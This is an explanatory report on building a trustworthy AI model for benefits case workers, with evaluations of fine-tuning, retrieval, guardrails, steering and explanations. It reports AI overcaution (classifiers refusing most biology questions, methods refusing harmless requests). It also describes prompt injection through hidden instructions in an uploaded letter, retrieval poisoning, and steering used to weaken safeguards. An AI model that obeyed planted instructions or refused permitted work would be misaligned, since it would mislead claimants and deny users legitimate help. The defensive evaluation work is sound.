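The benefits firm could upload examples to a fine-tuning service, and the company that owns the model would train and run a customised version. If the model's weights are open, the firm could instead train and run it itself. Either way, it will probably use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. LoRA takes little compute, but it doesn't prevent side effects. Schreiber and Goldstein found them when using it, as did Domingues and colleagues.

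Open weights give the firm more control over those effects. It can save the model every few training steps, test each version and keep the last one that behaves well. A fine-tuning service may not allow this. Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't get the intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they instead cut the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. A multiplier of 0.03 removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the performance on the task.

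Fine-tuning suits behaviour that stays the same from year to year, such as using plain language, asking for missing facts or admitting uncertainty. It is a poor way to teach an earnings limit that changes every April, because the firm would have to retrain the model each year, and the model might still give the old figure. Fine-tuning can also change the firm's legal duties.

After any fine-tuning, the firm should compare the new model with the one it started from on:

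- its own benefits questions, including those that the old model got right;
- general ability, coherence and instruction-following;
- refusals, both of harmful requests and of harmless questions that sound alarming;
- questions asked neutrally and then again with a mistaken belief in them ("she works sixteen hours, so she can't claim, right?");
- identical cases with different names, and requests for private details from earlier in the conversation;
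- summaries of letters that contain false or offensive claims;
- open questions unrelated to benefits, some of them laid out like the training examples.

If money allows, the firm should also train a control model on the same requests with carefully checked answers, as Domingues and colleagues did, and run the training more than once. A handful of test questions is not enough, because a model that gives eight acceptable answers in a row could still have a true failure rate as high as 31 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. After a hundred acceptable answers in a row, that upper limit falls to about 3 per cent.

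### The people who supply ratings

Raters may be paid workers following written guidelines, specialists, or users who click a button. Their choices shape the reward, but the developer decides which questions they see, what they should look for and how much their choices count. A case worker who clicks thumbs-up after reading a clear answer is rating how plausible it sounds, since the claimant's award may not be decided for weeks. If the firm wants comparisons that reflect accuracy, it should ask benefits specialists to make them while consulting the regulations.

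Ratings can also reveal personal information. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that preference data may contain requests, answers, choices and personal context, which a model can memorise and later repeat. As in pre-training, one remedy is to add random noise. According to *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026), a version of DPO that does this performs about as well as the ordinary method and formally guarantees privacy for each preference. The guarantee applies to each preference separately, so a case worker who rates hundreds of answers has weaker protection than someone who rates one. It also covers only the preferences, so the firm would still have to remove claimants' details from the requests and answers before sending them to anyone for training.

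## Grounding answers in documents, knowledge graphs and search tools

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a request and gives them to the model along with the request. This suits a figure that changes every April, which is hard to train into a model but easy to supply with the question. The benefits firm can update the earnings limit by replacing a document.

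The closest real counterpart to the benefits assistant is GOV.UK Chat, which the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) opened to the public in May 2026. It uses about 80,000 pages of official guidance to answer everyday questions, according to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026). *GOV.UK Chat*, an archived government page, says the project preferred RAG to fine-tuning because the guidance is updated often.

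### From a question to a cited answer

The builder does the first two steps below in advance, and the software does the others each time someone asks a question.

1. Split the documents into passages. If a cut falls between a rule and its exception, a search may return only the rule, so each passage should keep its heading, source and dates of validity.
2. Index the passages so that software can search them quickly, by their words, their meaning or both.
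3. Retrieve the passages that best match the question, perhaps 50 of them.
4. Rank these again with a slower program that reads the question and each passage together, and keep the best few.
5. Build the prompt from the firm's instructions, the numbered passages and the question.
6. Have the model answer and give the number of the passage behind each claim. The software turns the numbers into links.

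A common method of searching by words is BM25, which scores a passage d for a question q by adding up, over every word t in the question,

IDF(t) × f(k + 1) / [f + k(1 − b + b × length of d / average length)]

where f is how often the word occurs in the passage, IDF(t) is larger for rarer words, and k and b are settings. With k at 1.2 and a passage of average length, one occurrence of a word contributes 1 × IDF and three contribute only 1.57 × IDF, so repetition has diminishing returns.

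Semantic search, or search by meaning, uses a model to turn each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares two texts by the angle between their embeddings. A case worker who types "renting from her mum" may find a rule about "close relatives" even though the rule uses none of those words. Searching by words is better for form numbers and the exact names of benefits, so many builders combine the two. GOV.UK Chat uses semantic search, according to GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

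The citations in step 6 need care because the model generates them the same way it generates the rest of its text, so it can cite a real passage for a claim that the passage does not support. Tools that estimate which passage influenced an answer do not check whether the passage supports it.

### Finding the passage, following it, and whether it is true

A grounded answer is correct only if the search found the right passage, the answer follows from that passage, and the passage itself is true. Each of these conditions can fail separately, and each failure needs a different fix.

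An error by GOV.UK Chat shows why the difference matters. The tax specialist Dan Neidle asked whether a £1,000 pay rise from £99,000 would affect his tax-free childcare. The assistant replied that the scheme has no upper income limit, although parents lose eligibility at a £100,000 threshold, according to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*. The search may have missed the passage with the limit, or the model may have received the passage and ignored it. Nobody can tell which from the answer alone, but a builder who logs the retrieved passages can check quickly.

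Suppose, with invented figures, that the benefits assistant finds the right passage for 90 per cent of questions. When it has the passage, 95 per cent of its answers are supported. When the passage is missing, it abstains half the time and otherwise answers without support. Writing r for the first rate, g for the second and a for the third:

- supported answers = r × g = 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5 per cent
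- unsupported answers = r(1 − g) + (1 − r)(1 − a) = 4.5 + 5 = 9.5 per cent
- abstentions = (1 − r) × a = 5 per cent

The next table shows what happens if the firm halves one kind of failure at a time.

| Improvement | Supported | Unsupported | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 9.5% | 5% |
| Search misses the passage 5% of the time, not 10% | 90.25% | 7.25% | 2.5% |
| Answers depart from the passage 2.5% of the time, not 5% | 87.75% | 7.25% | 5% |
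| Without the passage, the model answers 25% of the time, not 50% | 85.5% | 7% | 7.5% |

Better search helps most overall, because it adds nearly 5 supported answers per 100 questions and removes almost as many unsupported ones as better abstention does. Better abstention may be the cheapest to try, since it can start with a change to the instructions, but a more cautious model may also decline questions it could have answered. If it abstained on 3 per cent of the questions for which it had the passage, the firm would lose about 2.6 supported answers per 100 questions, as many as the unsupported ones it avoided.

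Even with all three improvements, 3.6 answers per 100 questions would be unsupported, or one in 27 of the answers given. Some of those would be right by luck, but the earlier calculation about checking put the tolerable error rate at one in 48, so case workers would probably still have to look things up.

The figures also don't account for whether the passages are true. If 3 per cent of the passages behind supported answers are out of date, another 2.6 answers per 100 are faithful to their sources but wrong. Better search and abstention don't remove these errors.

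Experiments confirm that models depend heavily on what the search supplies. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) put 1,000 harmless questions to five open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The models got 4 to 10 per cent right without documents and 82 to 92 per cent right with text containing the answer. Accuracy fell to between 20 and 33 per cent when the researchers mixed distracting passages with a limited amount of text containing the answer. Because the mixture had less evidence as well as more distraction, the fall can't be attributed to distraction alone. The result still suggests that giving a model more passages helps much less than giving it the right one.

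GDS's results are close to the worked example. Its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76 per cent in the earliest benchmark to 90 per cent, which GDS attributes to its data scientists' work and to better underlying models. Subject experts and automated tools judged the answers. Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots* says the assistant answered 88 per cent of questions within its scope, helped by asking people to clarify vague ones. If both figures described the same questions, which they may not, about 79 in 100 would get an accurate answer, 9 an inaccurate one and 12 none. A single accuracy score doesn't show whether the search or the model caused the errors.

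### What citations are worth

An answer with links can be checked, but it may still be wrong. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, is one of the largest international studies of this problem in news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked each assistant to use their broadcaster's material where possible, then rated 2,709 responses.

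Evaluators found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of responses. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 per cent of responses. They included claims that the cited source did not support, missing sources and unverifiable references. Another measure, accuracy, showed significant problems in 20 per cent of responses. In one response, Gemini attributed a claim about Elon Musk to Radio France but linked to a British newspaper's video that didn't contain the claim. The Radio France material was satire, which Gemini presented as fact.

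Results varied widely around the average. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of responses, against 24 per cent for ChatGPT and 15 per cent for both Copilot and Perplexity. A similar design can therefore give very different results depending on how a company builds it. The subject mattered too. Leaving sourcing aside, 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had significant problems, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Benefit rules change less often than a death toll, so the 45 per cent figure is a poor guide to how a benefits assistant would perform.

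The raters worked for broadcasters that want more control over how AI companies use their material, so they had a stake in the results. The responses date from May and June 2025. On the BBC's own questions, the share of responses with significant problems had already fallen from 51 per cent in an earlier round to 37 per cent. The EBU has been looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, but in July Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures.

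A newer study by the company Forum AI covered more than 3,100 questions and found at least one factual error in nearly 36 per cent of answers about elections. It also found that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried errors, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so these findings need independent confirmation. If the citation finding is right, a case worker who treats strong-looking citations as a sign of quality will fail to check the answers most likely to contain buried errors.

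Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, so the firm should test its citations itself. It should measure both the share of claims that have a supporting citation and the share of citations that support their claim, because an assistant that cites everything can do well on the first and badly on the second. If an answer makes five claims and gives four citations, and three of those citations each support a different claim, it scores 60 per cent on the first measure and 75 per cent on the second.

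### What a knowledge graph adds

A knowledge graph stores facts as short statements that link two things by a named relation, such as "housing support – has earnings limit – £400 a week" (an invented figure). Each statement can include its source and the dates between which it applies.

A knowledge graph helps with questions that depend on several rules. Whether a claimant who rents from her brother can get help may depend on who counts as a relative, what kind of tenancy she has and which exceptions apply, and the answers may be in three documents. A passage search may find only one of them, whereas a program can follow the graph's links from one statement to the next. The firm can also check the graph automatically for conflicts, such as two earnings limits that apply on the same day, or compare a figure in a draft answer with the stored one.

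The main drawback is that someone must turn the regulations into statements and keep them current. Software can help, but an extraction error will look as authoritative as a correct entry. Some rules also don't fit the format. For example, an official may have to judge whether a tenancy between relatives is genuine, so a yes-or-no entry would misrepresent the law. A sensible compromise is to put amounts, dates and definitions in the graph and leave rules that require judgement as text.

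Of the papers that Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues read closely, only two discuss knowledge graphs, so their review offers little evidence of how well these graphs work.

### What live search adds and risks

A search tool lets the model query the web while it answers, so it can find a rule that changed yesterday, before the firm has updated its collection. But the firm gives up control over what the model reads, and the same question may bring up different pages next week.

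The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has recorded both effects. From February 2026, its staff asked several chatbots about claims just before publishing fact checks of those claims, and again afterwards. They found 39 major errors in the first five months. Some models' answers became correct within days, often citing the new fact check, but others remained wrong. One Gemini model supported a false claim about King Charles with links to fake news articles.

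People also plant material for chatbots to find. In August 2025, the ratings company NewsGuard tested whether ten chatbots would repeat a Russian influence operation's claim that a Moldovan politician had compared his people to sheep. The Decoder reported that six did, and that Perplexity cited social media posts as credible sources. In January 2026, the 11 chatbots in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) still repeated false claims more than 28 per cent of the time. NewsGuard used only ten claims, chosen because they were false and spreading, so the figure is not an error rate for ordinary questions.

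Choosing a model's evidence in advance can improve its answers. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere asked 15 models to predict professional fact-checkers' ratings of more than 6,000 political claims. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that the models struggled but did better with curated evidence. The benefits firm could apply this by limiting search to a list of official sites and saving a dated copy of every page the model reads. An auditor would need those copies to reconstruct why the assistant gave a particular answer.

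### Outdated, conflicting and planted documents

Even assistants from the largest companies often give outdated information. Starting in mid-July 2026, Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, as reported in its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The answers were generally right. But TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reported that when asked how much money asylum seekers receive, several chatbots gave a weekly rate of £8.86, which had changed to £9.95 in June 2025. Gemini and Claude sometimes presented the old figure as current more than a year later.

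Adding the new regulation to the collection does not solve this if the old one stays. The two may be identical except for one number, so they match a question almost equally well and the search can return either. Nor can the firm delete the old version, because a case worker dealing with a backdated claim needs last year's limit. The firm should keep both, store the dates each was in force, and have the software select the version by the date the claim concerns.

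Documents can also conflict when all of them are current. National regulations may set a general rule while the council's own policy allows extra help, or a leaflet may simplify a rule so much that it becomes inaccurate. The model can't reliably identify which text prevails. The builder can label each document with its authority and write an order of precedence into the instructions, but the council has to decide the order. If the council can't decide, the assistant should show both passages and refer the question to a person.

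Besides introducing false facts, planted documents can bias a RAG system's answers or make it reveal private passages, according to research cited in *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models*. Souly and colleagues needed about 250 documents to poison a model during pre-training, but a single passage may be enough to poison a RAG system's answers if the search ranks it highly. For instance, a claimant's uploaded letter could contain hidden instructions to treat the claim as approved. The firm should keep such letters apart from the regulations and restrict who can add to the collection. Filtering retrieved text can add further protection.

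### Why adding documents can make a model less safe

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, found that most of the 11 models they tested gave more harmful answers when given reliable documents to answer from. They split English Wikipedia into about 20 million paragraphs and asked the models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without the five paragraphs that the search algorithm BM25 ranked highest for each question. Another model judged whether each response was safe.

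Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent when it was given retrieved documents. Harmful documents were not the main cause, since 5.3 per cent of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer and the rate with the remaining sets was still 7.9 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate hardly changed, at 0.3 per cent without documents and 0.7 per cent with safe ones. Gemma-7B appeared safe partly because it was bad at using documents. It also refused 22 per cent of harmless questions.

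An and colleagues noticed that in unsafe responses, models sometimes put harmless information to harmful use. One model turned a document about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. Models also added information they had learned in training, despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that a request to summarise sources differs from the direct questions that models learn to refuse in safety training, so the model treats it as an ordinary task and, once it starts answering, draws on anything it has learned. They did not test this explanation directly.

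To separate the possible causes, Indira Saravanan and Fraser put 346 harmful questions to their five models under four conditions: no documents, documents containing the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. All five models gave harmful responses most often when the documents contained the answer and least often when the documents were random, so a longer prompt alone does not explain the effect.

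Documents on the same topic made a clear difference only for Qwen-2.5-7B, which in one case stated that the documents lacked the information and then supplied it anyway. That fits An and colleagues' explanation. Three other models returned to about their original rate or below it, and Phi-4 stayed slightly above, so the explanation seems to hold for some models and not others. The researchers ran each test once, and their three automated judges agreed only moderately, so small differences mean little. They tested no commercial models because asking the questions would have broken the services' terms.

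The random documents also changed why models refused. Without documents, Phi-4 declined one question about causing fatal car accidents because the request was harmful, but when given documents about gardening, it declined because they didn't mention the subject. That second kind of refusal may disappear once someone adds a relevant document. The benefits firm should therefore run its safety tests on the whole product with its real collection, and repeat them when the collection grows. For example, guidance on how investigators detect undeclared earnings is harmless in itself, but a model could turn it into advice on hiding earnings.

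### What the builder maintains and the council supplies

The benefits firm has to maintain the document collection as carefully as the software. It must load new rules before they take effect, mark old ones with an end date, and remove withdrawn pages from both the index and the file store. It must also keep personal data out, as GDS does with the pages behind GOV.UK Chat, or, where case files are necessary, limit each search to files the case worker may open.

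The firm needs a set of test questions with the correct passage marked for each, so that it can check whether the system finds the right passage separately from whether it answers correctly. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), built from 2,781 pages of the UK government's website, could provide some initial questions about national rules, but not about the council's own policies. The firm should rerun its questions whenever it changes the documents, the way it splits them, the search method or the model, and should log the passages used for every answer.

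The council has to supply what the firm can't know:

- its local policies, with start and end dates, and notice of changes before they apply;
- a named person who confirms that each document is current and settles conflicts between them;
- benefits specialists to mark the correct passages and judge a sample of answers;
- rules on which staff may see which files;
- time for case workers to open the links.

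The specialists are especially important for checking answers that are correct but misleading. When the consumer organisation Which? asked GOV.UK Chat whether people start paying tax when they earn £12,570 a year, the assistant said no. This is correct because tax starts with the next penny, as Which? explains in *Government launches AI chatbot*, but it could mislead someone trying to find out when deductions start. An automated comparison with the source would probably pass the answer, while a specialist would see that it needs more explanation.

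## Steering and filtering a finished model's answers

Even with the right documents, an assistant may help with a harmful request, refuse a harmless one or ignore part of its instructions. The benefits firm can change the text that goes into its rented model and check the text that comes out. Someone who has the model's weights can also change how the software picks each word or alter the model's calculations as it runs.

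### Instructions and examples in the prompt

Anyone who can send text to a model can do prompt engineering. The firm might write standing instructions for the assistant to ask for missing facts and to say when the regulations don't settle a question.

The prompt can also contain in-context examples, which are sample requests with good answers for the model to imitate. If every example ends in a refusal, the model may start refusing ordinary questions. A method called goal prioritisation therefore includes one example of a harmless request being answered and one of a harmful request being refused, along with a rule that safety comes before helpfulness.

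Other methods make the model assess the request first. SAGE has the model judge whether the request is safe and then respond in the same reply. Intention analysis uses two turns, with the model working out what the user wants in the first and using that analysis to answer in the second. A firm can also have the model draft an answer and then ask it separately whether the draft is harmful. These last two methods need extra turns, which add cost and delay.

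Prompts are easy to read, log and undo, but a model may not follow them, as An and colleagues found when they told models to use only the supplied documents.

### Guardrails before and after the model

A guardrail can check the request before the model receives it, the answer before the user sees it, or both. When it finds a problem, it can block the text, delete part of it, ask the model to try again, or pass the request to a weaker model or a person.

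The simplest guardrails are fixed rules, such as a pattern that catches last year's earnings limit. They are fast and easy to inspect, but a pattern for "£400" misses "four hundred pounds". A small classifier can score each text, as when filtering training data. A language model used as a judge can make more use of context, but it costs more to run. Builders often combine the three. Most guardrails target safety, and *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* describes factuality as their least developed use. The firm is therefore unlikely to find a ready-made guardrail that recognises a misstated benefit rule.

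A guardrail can miss harmful text or wrongly flag harmless text. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example "How can I not bomb the test at school?", which a filter looking for dangerous words might block. Declining harmless requests is called over-refusal, and a model can do it even without a guardrail.

### Why most blocked requests can be innocent

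Suppose, with invented figures, that case workers send 100,000 requests and 100 of them are harmful. A guardrail catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the others. It then:

- blocks 95 harmful requests and misses 5;
- blocks 999 harmless requests and lets 98,901 through.

The guardrail is right about 99 per cent of all requests, yet 999 of the 1,094 it blocks, or 91 per cent, are innocent. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the guardrail catches, and f its false-alarm rate, then

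innocent share of blocked requests = (1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + pc]

The next table keeps p at one in 1,000 and c at 95 per cent.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless requests blocked | Innocent share of blocked requests |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 98% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 84% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 34% |

The lower rows look better than they should because c is held fixed. Raising a classifier's threshold to avoid false alarms normally makes it miss more harmful requests too. If a case worker has to spend five minutes with the regulations after each false alarm, the 999 in the example take up about 83 hours. That would be well worth it to stop 95 attempts to extract claimants' medical records, but probably not to stop 95 rude messages.

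### What deployed classifiers achieve

Published false-alarm rates vary widely. *PGuard* (2026) reports that versions of its guardrail blocked between 3.7 and 5.1 per cent of harmless text requests from real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that refused 0.05 per cent of a month's requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. That system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which probably explains much of the difference.

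That system first checks every exchange with a probe of the model's internal calculations, which adds very little computation. It then sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5 per cent of traffic, to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and combines both scores to make the final decision. Google has also added probes to Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

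The new system refuses about a third less production traffic than the older design, 0.05 per cent against 0.073 per cent, when the comparison uses Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the older one. The improvement looks nearly eightfold against the figure in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which reported that the older version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The 0.05 per cent includes any requests that really were harmful, so it is an upper limit on the rate of false alarms, and the share of blocked requests that were innocent can't be worked out from it. The reduction in computing is clearer, as the new system needs 3.5 per cent as much as the older one. Testers also found one serious way around the new system in about 198,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the older design. All the researchers work at Anthropic, which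 sells the model.

A catch rate on its own is even less informative, because a monitor that blocked every prompt, harmless or not, would score 100 per cent. OpenAI's monitor for the o3 and o4-mini models blocked 98.7 per cent of risky biology and chemistry prompts in tests, according to NerdsChalk's *OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini Models Achieve 98.7% Success Rate*, but that figure alone doesn't show how many harmless prompts it would block.

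Average rates can also hide heavy losses in particular subjects, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic set its classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". At launch, the classifiers blocked almost all biology questions. A weaker model answered these questions in Anthropic's own apps, but developers using the API got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback.

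Tech Jacks Solutions cites early company data showing a fallback to the weaker model in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Yet *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On a test of graduate-level science, its accuracy was 93 per cent when the weaker model could answer the questions it refused, and 56 per cent when refusals counted as failures. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to spell out harmless uses and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in the company's tests.

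Many questions about disability benefits mention illnesses and drugs, so the benefits firm should test those questions separately and record which model answered. It also needs to know what caused each refusal. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, kept the guardrail, models and test requests the same and changed only the testing conditions. The guardrail caused 0 per cent of the refusals in one setting, 41 to 45 per cent in another and 99 per cent in a third, and the model caused the rest. If the firm counts only total refusals, it could pay for a guardrail that has no effect.

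A system can also respond to a doubtful request without blocking it. OpenAI trained its GPT-5 models to give as much help as its safety rules allow, because refusing outright works poorly for requests that have both good and bad uses. The benefits firm could give its assistant a similar instruction. If someone asked how investigators find undeclared earnings, the assistant could explain what claimants must report and leave out the investigators' methods.

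### Changing the choice of the next word

A model scores every possible next token, and these scores determine each token's probability. Some rented services let a builder control how random the choice of token is, but decoding methods that rewrite the scores need access to them.

Contrastive decoding compares two sets of scores:

adjusted score = z − λ × z_ref

Here z is the model's normal score for a token, z_ref is the token's score from a reference that tends to produce bad answers, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The ROSE method gets its reference by instructing the same model to give harmful answers.

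Suppose someone asks for help to forge a tenancy agreement, and the model's first word can only be "Sure" or "Sorry". "Sure" scores 2.0 and "Sorry" scores 1.5, so the model opens with "Sorry" 38 per cent of the time. With the harmful instruction, the scores are 3.0 and 0.5. If λ is 0.5, subtracting half of these from the original scores leaves 0.5 for "Sure" and 1.25 for "Sorry", and the probability of "Sorry" rises to 68 per cent. But ordinary, correct words also score highly with the harmful instruction, so subtracting too much damages the text.

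Another method, DoLa, contrasts the model's later layers with its earlier ones, on the theory that the later layers hold more settled knowledge. It therefore needs access to the model's internals as well as its output scores.

### Steering the model's calculations

Between reading the prompt and scoring the next token, the model represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. To steer it, an engineer collects examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour, such as supported and unsupported claims, and computes the difference between their average activations at a chosen layer:

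v = (average activation for wanted examples) − (average activation for unwanted examples)

While the model runs, the software adds a multiple of this vector to the current activation h:

h′ = h + αv

If the two averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2), their difference, v, would be (2, −1). With α at 0.5, adding αv would change an activation of (1, 1) to (2, 0.5). Real activations have thousands of numbers. A negative α pushes the model in the opposite direction, so the same technique can weaken a safeguard.

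The vector captures every consistent difference between the two sets of examples. If the supported claims are also shorter, steering towards them may make answers shorter as well as better supported. The engineer has to choose the layer and strength by trial and error, and needs access to the model's weights to steer it.

### Eight methods on four models

Si and colleagues tested eight training-free methods on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. Four change the prompt: the safety instructions published with Llama 2, SAGE, goal prioritisation and intention analysis. Two others steer activations. Of these, contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds a vector, as described above, and spectral editing (SEA) keeps the patterns typical of good examples and suppresses those typical of bad ones. The last two, DoLa and ROSE, change token scores.

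They measured safety by the share of 200 harmful requests that a model refused, and over-refusal by the share it refused of 200 harmless requests that sound alarming. They used multiple-choice tests to measure truthfulness and bias, and had another language model rate the usefulness of open-ended answers from 1 to 10. The next table gives the results for Mistral-7B.

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Truthfulness test | Bias test (higher is better) | Usefulness |
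|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 9% | 48.7% | 86.7% | 8.18 |
| Llama 2 instructions | 90% | 23% | 50.4% | 76.8% | 7.84 |
| SAGE | 100% | 100% | 45.4% | 61.6% | 9.05 |
| Goal prioritisation | 99% | 38% | 46.3% | 47.0% | 8.93 |
| Intention analysis | 99% | 36% | 47.6% | 50.7% | 7.36 |
| CAA, towards refusal | 75% | 19% | 45.0% | 80.2% | 5.59 |
| CAA, against flattery | 79% | 18% | 47.6% | 68.7% | 1.74 |
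| SEA, for truthfulness | 67% | 7% | 48.3% | 86.1% | 7.90 |
| SEA, against bias | 51% | 4% | 41.9% | 89.3% | 5.07 |
| DoLa, upper layers | 70% | 5% | 48.7% | 86.7% | 8.18 |
| ROSE | 82.5% | 12% | 56.1% | 67.7% | 7.16 |

**Prompts.** On all four models, every prompt method increased refusals of harmful requests and lowered the score on the bias test. SAGE lowered truthfulness on all four, while the Llama 2 instructions raised it on all four. Part of the apparent increase in bias may be confusion about the format. The bias questions had the same bare layout as a general-knowledge test. On that test, goal prioritisation cut the 70-billion-weight model's score from 63.8 to 22.2 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

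The refusal figures also need caution. Si and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list that includes "I cannot" but also the words "illegal" and "harmful". A helpful answer could easily contain one of these words, especially under SAGE, which makes the model discuss safety first. That may be why SAGE seems to refuse everything. Its protection was also uneven, since one of two automated attacks on Mistral-7B got past it on every harmful request.

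**Steering.** Si and colleagues conclude that internal methods are better for truthfulness and bias but reduce usefulness. Their figures support the loss of usefulness more than the advantage in truthfulness and bias. On the largest model, steering against flattery raised truthfulness from 41.1 to 44.3 per cent and lowered usefulness from 8.95 to 6.40. Settings that suit one model can also badly harm another. Spectral editing against bias helped on Mistral and Llama 2 but lowered the bias score on both Llama 3.1 models, even though its examples came from that test's own training questions. Spectral editing for truthfulness reduced the largest model's usefulness to 1, the lowest possible rating, so its answers were probably meaningless.

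**Token scores.** DoLa had small effects. The rise in refusals from 67.5 to 70 per cent in the table is only five more in 200, which could be chance. ROSE had far larger effects. It had the highest truthfulness score of any single method on every model, though only by a small margin on Llama 2. It also lowered every model's bias score, and on the largest model it reduced refusals of harmful requests from 88 to 70 per cent. If these other effects are acceptable, ROSE is a stronger candidate than steering for improving truthfulness.

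The methods also differ in speed and price. On Llama-2-7B, an answer took 8.6 seconds without any method, 7.9 to 9.6 with the prompt methods, 8.0 to 13.1 with steering, 10.4 with DoLa and 19.3 with ROSE, which runs the model twice for every token. Goal prioritisation was no slower, but it lengthened the average input from 86 tokens to 896, which raises the price for a firm that pays by the token.

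### Combining methods

Si and colleagues also tried eight combinations on Llama-2-7B, each with one method from every level. None improved safety, truthfulness and bias together.

They name the Llama 2 instructions, spectral editing for truthfulness and DoLa as the best overall combination. It raised refusals of harmful requests from 98.5 to 100 per cent and truthfulness from 31.5 to 33.7 per cent. But it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 40 to 83 per cent, which would make it useless for most products. With ROSE in place of DoLa, truthfulness rose to 36.2 per cent and refusals of harmless requests fell slightly, from 40 to 37 per cent. Usefulness dropped from 6.96 to 5.91 with ROSE and to 6.20 with DoLa. All four combinations that included spectral editing against bias brought usefulness below 2.

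Llama 2 is an old model that already refused nearly all the harmful requests, so the trial could show little gain in safety. The trial is more useful as evidence that two methods can interfere with each other than as a guide to which ones to combine.

### Choosing a method

Access narrows the choice first, and the failure that the builder most wants to prevent narrows it further.

| Failure | With a rented model | With the weights | Side effect to limit |
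|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Safety instructions, then a guardrail | The same, perhaps with a probe | Refusals of harmless questions |
| False statements | Better documents, then instructions to abstain | Contrastive decoding such as ROSE | Bias, unsafe answers and waiting time |
| Unequal treatment | Instructions, tested on identical cases with different names | Steering tuned to that particular model | Less useful answers |
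| Leaks of personal details | A guardrail that removes them from answers | The same | Deletion of details the case worker needs |

Before running any tests, the builder should write down the largest side effect it will accept. It should then adopt the simplest method that reduces the chosen failure enough and stays within that limit. For example, the benefits firm might decide that the assistant may refuse at most one harmless question in 200. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the firm would need to see no refusals in about 600 harmless test questions. If no method passes, the firm should send that kind of question to a person.

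## Giving reasons and stating uncertainty

A case worker has to decide how far to rely on an assistant's answer. The assistant can help by giving a reason or stating how sure it is. But people tend to rely more on an answer that comes with a reason, even when the answer is wrong, and the reason may have nothing to do with how the model produced the answer. The 2025 list offers little guidance here, since Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues took both "self-explanations" and "uncertainty expression" from the same six-page abstract.

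### Which words mattered

LIME and SHAP, the best-known explainability techniques, estimate how much each part of the input contributed to an output. They vary the input and observe how the output changes.

LIME makes many copies of a request with random words removed, runs the model on each copy and records the probability of the original answer. It then fits a weighted sum to these probabilities, with one weight per word, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. A word with a large positive weight made the original answer more probable.

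SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. A word's score is the average change in the model's output when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words. Suppose the assistant's probability of answering "yes" to the housing question depends on two facts, with these invented figures:

| Facts in the question | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
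| Neither | 50% |
| Sixteen hours' work only | 60% |
| Landlord is a relative only | 30% |
| Both | 20% |

Adding the landlord first lowers the probability by 20 points, and adding it second lowers it by 40, so its score is the average, −30. Adding the hours first raises the probability by 10 points, and adding them second lowers it by 10, so their score is 0. SHAP guarantees that the scores add up to the full change, here from 50 to 20 per cent. But a case worker who saw the zero would conclude that the hours made no difference, when their effect depended on the landlord.

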